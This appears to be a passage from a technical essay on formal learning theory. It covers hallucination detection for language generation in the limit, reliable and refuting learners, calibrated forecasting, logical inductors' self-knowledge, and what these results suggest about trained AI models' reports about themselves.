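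Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a countable list exactly when a learner can identify every language on that list. If we can identify K, we can detect invalid output by comparing G with the current conjecture on more and more strings. Conversely, suppose we have a detector. At step t, we take the languages among the first t that fit the data, run the detector on each as if it were G, and conjecture the first one it accepts. Of the languages listed before K, the data eventually eliminate those that lack a string of K, and the detector eventually rejects those that contain K and something more. K always fits the data and the detector eventually accepts it, so we settle on K.

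In the example with the squares, the detector cannot succeed when G is N. It would have to answer "invalid" if K is some Qₙ and "valid" if K is N. But the stream from the impossibility proof makes it answer "invalid" infinitely often, even though K is N.

With labelled examples, detection is possible on every countable list, because the labels make "all of G is valid" a refutable hypothesis. The detector answers "valid" until it sees a string in G labelled "not in K", then switches permanently to "invalid". It changes its mind at most once, like the bold learner in the raven problem.

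The impossibility theorem concerns a verdict on everything a model can produce. Its standard, success in the limit, is very easy to meet for a single string. A detector can answer "invalid" until the string appears among the examples and "valid" afterwards, and its verdict will converge to the truth on every list. But this detector would be useless in practice, because it rejects every true statement that has not yet appeared among the examples. Success in the limit is therefore too weak a standard for judging individual statements, and the theorem does not show how well a detector could judge them after a realistic amount of data.

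### From the model to real systems

Kleinberg and Mullainathan claim that the essential reason language generation is tractable does not depend on statistical regularities, since a learner can succeed even against an adversary. They do not object to the statistical methods that developers use. Their theorem supports the claim for validity, but a learner that ends up producing only squares also satisfies the theorem's criterion. So the theorem does not explain why language models produce such varied text, or why their training text is enough.

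The trade-off remains when examples are drawn at random. Kalavasis and colleagues also consider independent draws from a distribution that gives every string of K a positive probability. On lists that satisfy Angluin's condition, some generator's chance of missing exact breadth falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. On all other lists, every generator has some distribution for which this chance does not fall to 0. Even when the condition holds, the speed depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

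Karbasi and colleagues list further simplifications: every statement is either correct or incorrect, the examples contain no errors, the language model answers no prompts, and the detector has unlimited computing power. They argue that because these assumptions make detection easier, a negative result in their setting strongly suggests that detection is even harder in practice. But their setting also makes detection harder in one respect, because it requires a single detector to succeed for every language on the list, including languages that no real speaker or subject matter resembles. If there is good reason to rule out most of the list, the remaining problem may be identifiable.

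Real data can also contain a generator's own mistakes. Racca and colleagues (2026) studied a setting in which the adversary may mix the generator's earlier outputs into the examples. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of results in this field, includes a proof for this setting that uses a list of three languages from *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026). The proof shows that no deterministic learner that names a language from the list at each step can be sure of eventually naming only subsets of K. With clean data, a learner can identify K on every finite list.

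Kalavasis and colleagues and Karbasi and colleagues both connect negative examples with the feedback that developers give language models after their initial training. In one common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training. Karbasi and colleagues call such feedback essential and think their theorems partly explain its success. The theorems show that labels can supply information that positive examples lack, but they assume that every possible string eventually receives a correct label. Human raters judge a limited number of answers, sometimes wrongly, and may reward an answer for its tone. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some are wrong.

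In all these theorems, a string is valid if it belongs to K, and the examples are by definition members of K. To apply the theorems to factual claims, we have to let K be the set of true statements and assume that the training text contains only truths. Kalavasis and colleagues do not count a falsehood repeated from the training data, such as "The Earth is flat", as a hallucination. A generator that learned perfectly from a text with such errors would produce more of them, and its output would count as valid under the formal definition.

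## What a learner can truthfully report about its own learning

A learner can make claims about itself as well as about ravens or programs. It might report what it believes now, what it expects to believe later, that it has settled on the truth, that it can learn from the data it is receiving, or that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Requiring these reports to be true seems as sensible as requiring conjectures to fit the data. As with that requirement, we can ask whether a learner that obeys this one can still solve every problem it could solve otherwise.

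### Announcing success

Suppose a learner can mark a conjecture "settled", but only if the conjecture is right and the learner will never change it. Suppose also that the learner must eventually do this on every possible data stream. A learner can meet these conditions only on problems that some learner can solve with certainty.

To prove this, we modify a learner that meets the conditions. The modified learner outputs "?" until the original first outputs "settled", then gives the original's conjecture at that point as its final answer. This answer is right on every stream, so the modified learner learns with certainty.

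No learner can settle with certainty whether all ravens are black, so even an ideal learner cannot announce success on every stream in the raven problem.

More generally, if a learner says "settled" about H after certain data, it says the same on every possible stream that begins with those data. For the report to be truthful, H must be true on all of those streams, so the data must entail H. A learner can therefore be guaranteed to announce its success on H only if H is verifiable. In the emerald problem, it can announce success on "blue from the sixth on" when the sixth emerald turns out to be blue, but never on "all green".

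If the learner is allowed to stay silent, the bold learner can say "settled" only after seeing a white raven and still converge on every stream. But its announcement then adds no information beyond the observation of the white raven. If the learner is instead allowed to retract announcements, provided that they are true from some point on, the condition is too weak, because any learner that converges can meet it by saying "settled" after every observation.

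A stream of numbers is an *accumulation point* of a class of streams if, for every n, some other stream in the class has the same first n values. Zeugmann and Zilles report Lindner's theorem that if a program can learn a class by giving a single final answer, the class contains none of its own accumulation points. So no program can learn the class of streams that are 0 from some point on by giving a single final answer, because that class contains the stream of only 0s, which is one of its accumulation points.

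Extra information can make an announcement possible. One class contains the stream of only 0s and some of the streams with a single 1 at place i and 0s everywhere else. It includes such a stream only if every program that computes the stream has a number of at least i. Zeugmann and Zilles point out that a learner can learn this class with one final answer if it also receives a number s at least as large as the number of some program for the stream. Any 1 must then appear by place s, so the learner waits until that place before it announces "only 0s".

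A learner of the self-describing functions can announce success immediately, because each function's first value is the number of a program that computes it. But the announcement is true only if the stream is self-describing. If the stream begins with 5 and program 5 outputs only 7s, the announcement is false. Such a learner is trustworthy only if it, or someone else, can tell whether its data are of a kind it can learn.

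### Admitting failure

In the 1970s, Eliana Minicozzi and, independently, Lenore and Manuel Blum studied *reliable* learners. A learner is reliable if, on every computable stream, it either settles on a correct program or keeps changing its conjecture forever.

If a data-consistent learner settles on a conjecture, that conjecture is correct, because it fits every value in the stream. The simple learner of the class C, however, can settle on a program that earlier data already refuted. The guarantee of being correct after settling is a better argument for data-consistency than an appeal to good sense, because it is a specific benefit that a learner gains by checking its conjectures.

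The connection also holds in the other direction if we strengthen reliability. Zeugmann and Zilles report a theorem by Blum and Blum about learners that must be reliable even on functions undefined for some inputs. These learners can learn exactly the classes that programs fitting all the data can learn when the values arrive in any order.

An ideal learner can learn every computable stream by enumeration, so it never has to report failure on one. But requiring a program to be reliable, meaning that it never settles on a wrong conjecture, limits what it can learn. The first step in showing this is to combine two reliable programs by always adopting the conjecture of the one that has changed its conjecture less often so far. If either program learns the stream, the combined program eventually follows one that has stopped changing, and that program is right because it is reliable. So the combined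 program learns every stream that either program learns.

One reliable program learns the streams that are 0 from some point on. It conjectures the data up to the last non-zero value, followed by 0s, and changes its conjecture whenever another non-zero value arrives. If another reliable program could learn the self-describing functions, we could combine the two programs into one that learns both classes. But Bārzdiņš proved that no program can learn both, so no reliable program can learn the self-describing functions.

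Nobody watching a reliable learner can tell whether its latest change of mind was its last, so its failure never becomes evident at any particular time. In *Learning Recursive Functions Refutably*, Jain, Kinber and colleagues therefore let a learner refuse a stream by outputting a special symbol that means "I cannot learn this". They compare three rules, all of which require the learner to refuse every computable stream that it does not learn. Under the strictest rule, a refusal is final. Under a weaker rule, the learner may withdraw refusals but must eventually settle on refusing. Under the weakest rule, it must refuse infinitely often, which they show is equivalent to reliability. Programs can learn more under each weaker rule.

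| Rule for admitting failure | Streams that a program can learn under this rule, but not under the one above |
|---|---|
| Refuse once and for all | – |
| Settle on refusing | Non-zero numbers, followed by 0s forever |
| Refuse infinitely often | Any finite run of numbers, followed by 0s forever |
| No refusal required | Self-describing functions |

A program can learn the streams in the second row by refusing until the first 0 arrives and then conjecturing that only 0s will follow. If a non-zero number arrives after that, it refuses forever. A program whose refusals are final cannot learn these streams. Any run of non-zero numbers could be followed by only 0s, so the program must not refuse while it sees only non-zero numbers. It would then have to learn every computable stream without 0s. Gold's theorem rules this out, since we can turn any stream into one without 0s by adding 1 to each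 value.

No program that must settle on refusing can succeed on all the streams in the third row. Since the program has to learn every stream that ends in 0s, we can construct a stream for it as in the proof of Gold's theorem. It makes infinitely many wrong conjectures on that stream, so it neither learns it nor settles on refusing.

Jain and colleagues also characterise the classes for which a final refusal is possible. Each is contained in a learnable class, and a program can detect every computable stream outside that learnable class from finitely many data. The learner's hypothesis "I can learn this stream" is then refutable, like "all ravens are black". Their example is a class of self-describing functions f, where program f(0) must compute each f(n) in at most f(n + 1) steps. The learner runs program f(0) within these limits and refuses as soon as the program exceeds a limit or outputs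 a wrong value.

When a learner refuses a problem by reporting that it cannot learn something, its designers can modify it, give it other hypotheses or ask less of it. A final refusal is best because the designers can act on it at once. If the learner may withdraw its refusals, the designers have to decide how long to wait, and under the weakest rule a single refusal means very little.

### Judging the data so far

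Grieser, in *Reflexive Induktive Inferenz rekursiver Funktionen*, attributes the idea of a *reflecting* learner to work by Klaus Jantke in 1995. After each observation, such a learner reports "yes" or "no" on whether the data so far are acceptable, which means that some stream the learner can learn begins with them. Its reports must settle on "yes" for every stream it learns and on "no" if the data ever become unacceptable.

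Grieser distinguishes four versions of reflection. The basic version, *reflection in the limit*, allows the learner any finite number of wrong reports. In *optimistic* reflection the learner never rejects acceptable data, in *pessimistic* reflection it never approves unacceptable data, and in *exact* reflection it makes neither mistake.

These reports can be true without being informative. For the reliable program that learns the streams that are 0 from some point on, "yes" is always the correct report, because any finite run of data could continue with 0s forever. On the stream 1, 1, 1, …, this learner reports "yes" forever and never settles on a program.

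For ordinary learning in the limit, we can replace any reflecting program with one that always reports "yes". The new program copies the original's conjectures, except that when the original reports "no", it conjectures the data up to the last non-zero value, followed by 0s. It still learns every stream that the original learns, since the original's reports on those streams settle on "yes". If the data rule out all of those streams and only 0s follow, the original's reports settle on "no", so the new program learns that stream too. For any finite run of data, the new program therefore learns some stream that begins with it, so "yes" is always correct.

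So all four versions of reflection allow programs to learn the same classes in the limit. No reflecting program can learn all the self-describing functions, although that class is learnable. Suppose one could. By the previous argument, some program S would learn these functions and also at least one stream beginning with each finite run. After any run, some further data must make S change its conjecture, because streams that continue with a 0 need different programs from those that continue with a 1. By the recursion theorem, there is a program j that outputs its own number, then repeatedly searches for such data and outputs them. Its stream is self-describing, but S never settles on a conjecture for it and so fails to learn it.

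Reflection is still less restrictive than reliability. If a reliable program learns a class, we can combine it with the reliable learner of the streams that end in 0s, and the combined program can always report "yes". The class C from Wiehagen's proof contains a stream for every beginning, so a learner of C can also always report "yes", but no reliable program can learn C. Zeugmann and Zilles report a theorem of Minicozzi's that a reliably learnable class stays learnable if we add every stream made by changing finitely many values in one of its streams. Adding these streams to C would give us every computable stream of 0s and 1s, and no program can learn all of those.

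Grieser reports less uniform results for other kinds of learning, such as data-consistent learning or learning with one final answer, where some versions of reflection coincide and others do not.

### Forecasts that match frequencies

A forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day might claim to be *calibrated*, meaning that in the long run it rains on about 30% of the days when she says 30%, and likewise for her other forecasts. In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster gives probability 1 to being calibrated. She can still turn out to be miscalibrated, just as a learner who is certain of converging to the truth can fail to converge.

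David Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that no forecaster that computes its forecasts by a fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence, even with better data or more computing power. For any such rule, there is a sequence in which it rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and in each group the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points.

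Laplace's rule of succession shows how small the errors behind this mismatch can be. When dry and rainy days alternate forever, as on the rule's diagonal stream, its forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. If we group all forecasts between 45% and 55%, the rule looks well calibrated, since it rains on half of those days. The failure appears only when we separate forecasts of exactly 50%, which all fall on dry days, from those just below 50%, which all fall on rainy days.

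In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid miscalibration by choosing forecasts at random. An adversary who controls the weather may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must decide whether it rains before seeing today's random choice.

One procedure that works divides the probability scale into ten intervals and forecasts only their midpoints, 5%, 15%, 25% and so on. For each interval, the forecaster tracks how many rainy days would have to be added or removed to bring the frequency of rain after that forecast into the interval. If some interval needs no correction, she uses its midpoint. If every interval needs one, it must have rained too often after one forecast and too rarely after the next higher one, because it cannot rain less than 0% of the time after the lowest forecast or more than 100% of the time after the highest.

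Suppose that after forecasts of 45% it has rained on 12 more days than a frequency of 50% would give, and after forecasts of 55% on 6 fewer. The forecaster says 45% with probability 1/3 and 55% with probability 2/3, so that 12 × 1/3 equals 6 × 2/3. If it rains, a forecast of 45% increases the surplus by half a day and a forecast of 55% reduces the shortage by half a day. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. We measure the overall mismatch by squaring the surplus or shortage for each interval and adding the squares. With these probabilities, the expected increases and decreases cancel, apart from a small remainder, so the expected sum of squares grows by at most 1 per day.

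After a million days, the expected sum is at most a million, so the expected total correction over all ten intervals is at most √(10 × 1,000,000), or about 3,162 days. This is about 0.3% of the days, and the share keeps falling as the number of days grows. Narrower intervals give more precise calibration but take longer.

Calibration alone is a weak achievement. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, although a learner that has found the pattern would alternate between 0% and 100%. The random procedure can also give unstable answers. If asked twice on the same morning, the forecaster might say 45% and then 55%, although she has learned nothing in between.

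### Beliefs about present and future beliefs

A truthful learner might also report its own beliefs. Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone who knows something should know that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a reasoner may have implicit knowledge and it is unclear where the chain of knowing that one knows should stop. But they show that a logical inductor, whose probabilities are prices that no efficient trader can exploit, acquires a good deal of self-knowledge.

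A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so statements about them are mathematical statements and have prices too. Suppose statement A costs 50 cents today, and let B be the statement "today's price of A is between 40 and 60 cents". Anyone can later check B by rerunning the program. If a share of B costs only 70 cents, a trader who sees today's prices can buy one and gain 30 cents once B is checked. If this kept happening with new statements, the trader would profit without limit. The price of statements like B must therefore approach $1 when they are true by a clear margin and $0 when they are false by a clear margin.

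The margin may shrink over time, but it cannot be zero. Consider the sentence "the learner's current probability for this sentence is below ½". An arithmetical sentence can refer to itself in much the same way that a program can refer to its own number. Suppose the learner gave probability 1 to every true statement about its current probabilities and 0 to every false one. If its probability for this sentence were below ½, the sentence would be true, so its probability would have to be 1. If the probability were ½ or more, the sentence would be false, so its probability would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no learner can have perfect self-knowledge, however powerful it is.

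A logical inductor's price for the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" approaches 50 cents as the days go by. If the price were 45 cents, the sentence would be true, and a trader could buy a share and gain 55 cents. If the price were 55 cents, the sentence would be false, and a trader could sell a share and keep the 55 cents. Traders could repeat these trades for unlimited profit unless the price kept getting closer to 50 cents. The learner eventually assigns a probability near 1 to the price being between 49 and 51 cents, but only about ½ to its being below 50. It can therefore report its own price approximately, but not precisely enough to settle whether the sentence is true.

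This sentence is true exactly when its probability is below one half, which is the rule nature followed in the calibration theorem. Foster and Vohra's forecaster stays calibrated against this rule by choosing its forecasts at random. The logical inductor is deterministic, but it only has to withstand traders whose orders change continuously with the price, and who therefore cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

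Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the learner's price for a statement matches the price it expects to set on a later day. If it charged 50 cents today but expected to charge 60 next month, a trader could buy now and sell then. The learner may still expect its price to change, but it cannot predict the direction in which it will be wrong on average. With a price of 60 cents today, for example, it might consider prices of 90 and 30 cents equally likely next month, since their average is 60.

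The learner also comes to trust its later judgement. In the limit, the probability it assigns to a statement, given that the statement's price will later exceed 90 cents, is at least about 90%. This theorem also needs a gradual threshold, because a sharp one fails for sentences such as "next month's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If next month's price is 50 cents or more, that sentence is false, so the learner should not trust the price at all. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by giving little weight to prices only just above the threshold.

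Gödel showed that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for formal proof systems. A logical inductor can trust itself more because it needs only approximate confidence. But the probabilities it assigns to statements about itself, like its other probabilities, can be completely wrong on any finite number of days, so no theorem establishes whether today's self-report is reliable.

### Self-reports from trained AI systems

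The applications below to trained systems such as language models are inferences from theorems that Jantke, Grieser, Foster and Vohra, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not prove about such systems. We can treat training as a learner that takes in data and outputs a model, and treat the model's statements about itself as further outputs. The analogy is imperfect because the theorems mostly concern guarantees for every possible data stream over unlimited time, whereas a developer trains on finite data from a limited range of sources. An impossibility theorem therefore does not show that any particular self-report is false.

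Developers might want a model's reports about itself to be consistent both at one time and over time. Suppose a user asks a model whether it can translate Basque, then asks again in other words. If it answers "yes" and then "no", its reports at that time are inconsistent. If it instead answers "yes" in March and "no" in June, after more training, its reports within each month may be consistent, but it has retracted an earlier one.

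A ban on retraction limits even an ideal learner. The learner can't correct its first definite answer, so it can settle only questions that it could settle with certainty. A softer ban, called conservatism, allows retraction only when the data contradict the earlier report. This still prevents a learner from solving the swan problem if it can only choose between the two general answers. So if developers penalise a model for contradicting what earlier versions said about themselves, they may preserve mistakes that more data would have corrected. The theorems on logical induction suggest a better standard, which permits changes of mind unless the model could have predicted them.

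An ideal learner can keep its reports at any one time consistent with each other without giving anything up, if they concern ravens or arithmetic. A program can also keep its answers propositionally coherent, but no program can keep them coherent with everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Reports about its own probabilities are harder, because the self-referring sentence makes perfect accuracy impossible for every learner. This is a reason to accept approximate reports such as "about 50%", but not to accept a model that gives 90% under one phrasing and 20% under another.

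Self-reports can also easily agree with each other without being true. For example, a model that always claims to be certain is perfectly consistent. Rewarding agreement alone could therefore make a model's reports more uniform without making them more accurate, and the theorems give no reason to expect accuracy to improve.

If training makes a model give the same probability every time someone asks the same question, the model becomes a deterministic forecaster, and by the calibration theorem some sequence of outcomes will leave it miscalibrated. This matters little for the weather, which does not respond to forecasts. It could matter when people act on the forecast in ways that change the outcome, for example if they fix a fault only when the model gives a high probability of a breakdown.

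Grieser's definitions show a problem with reports of competence. A model that always says "I can handle this" might be right about every request and still give its users no useful information. Before relying on such a report, an evaluator should find out which inputs lead the model to say "no" and whether that refusal is final, since users can act on a refusal only if the model won't later withdraw it.

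Better self-knowledge would not solve every problem either. Karbasi and colleagues' detector can fail even if it knows everything a language model can produce, because it lacks information about the language. A model that understood itself perfectly would face the same problem if it had only positive examples and had to report whether all its possible output is valid.
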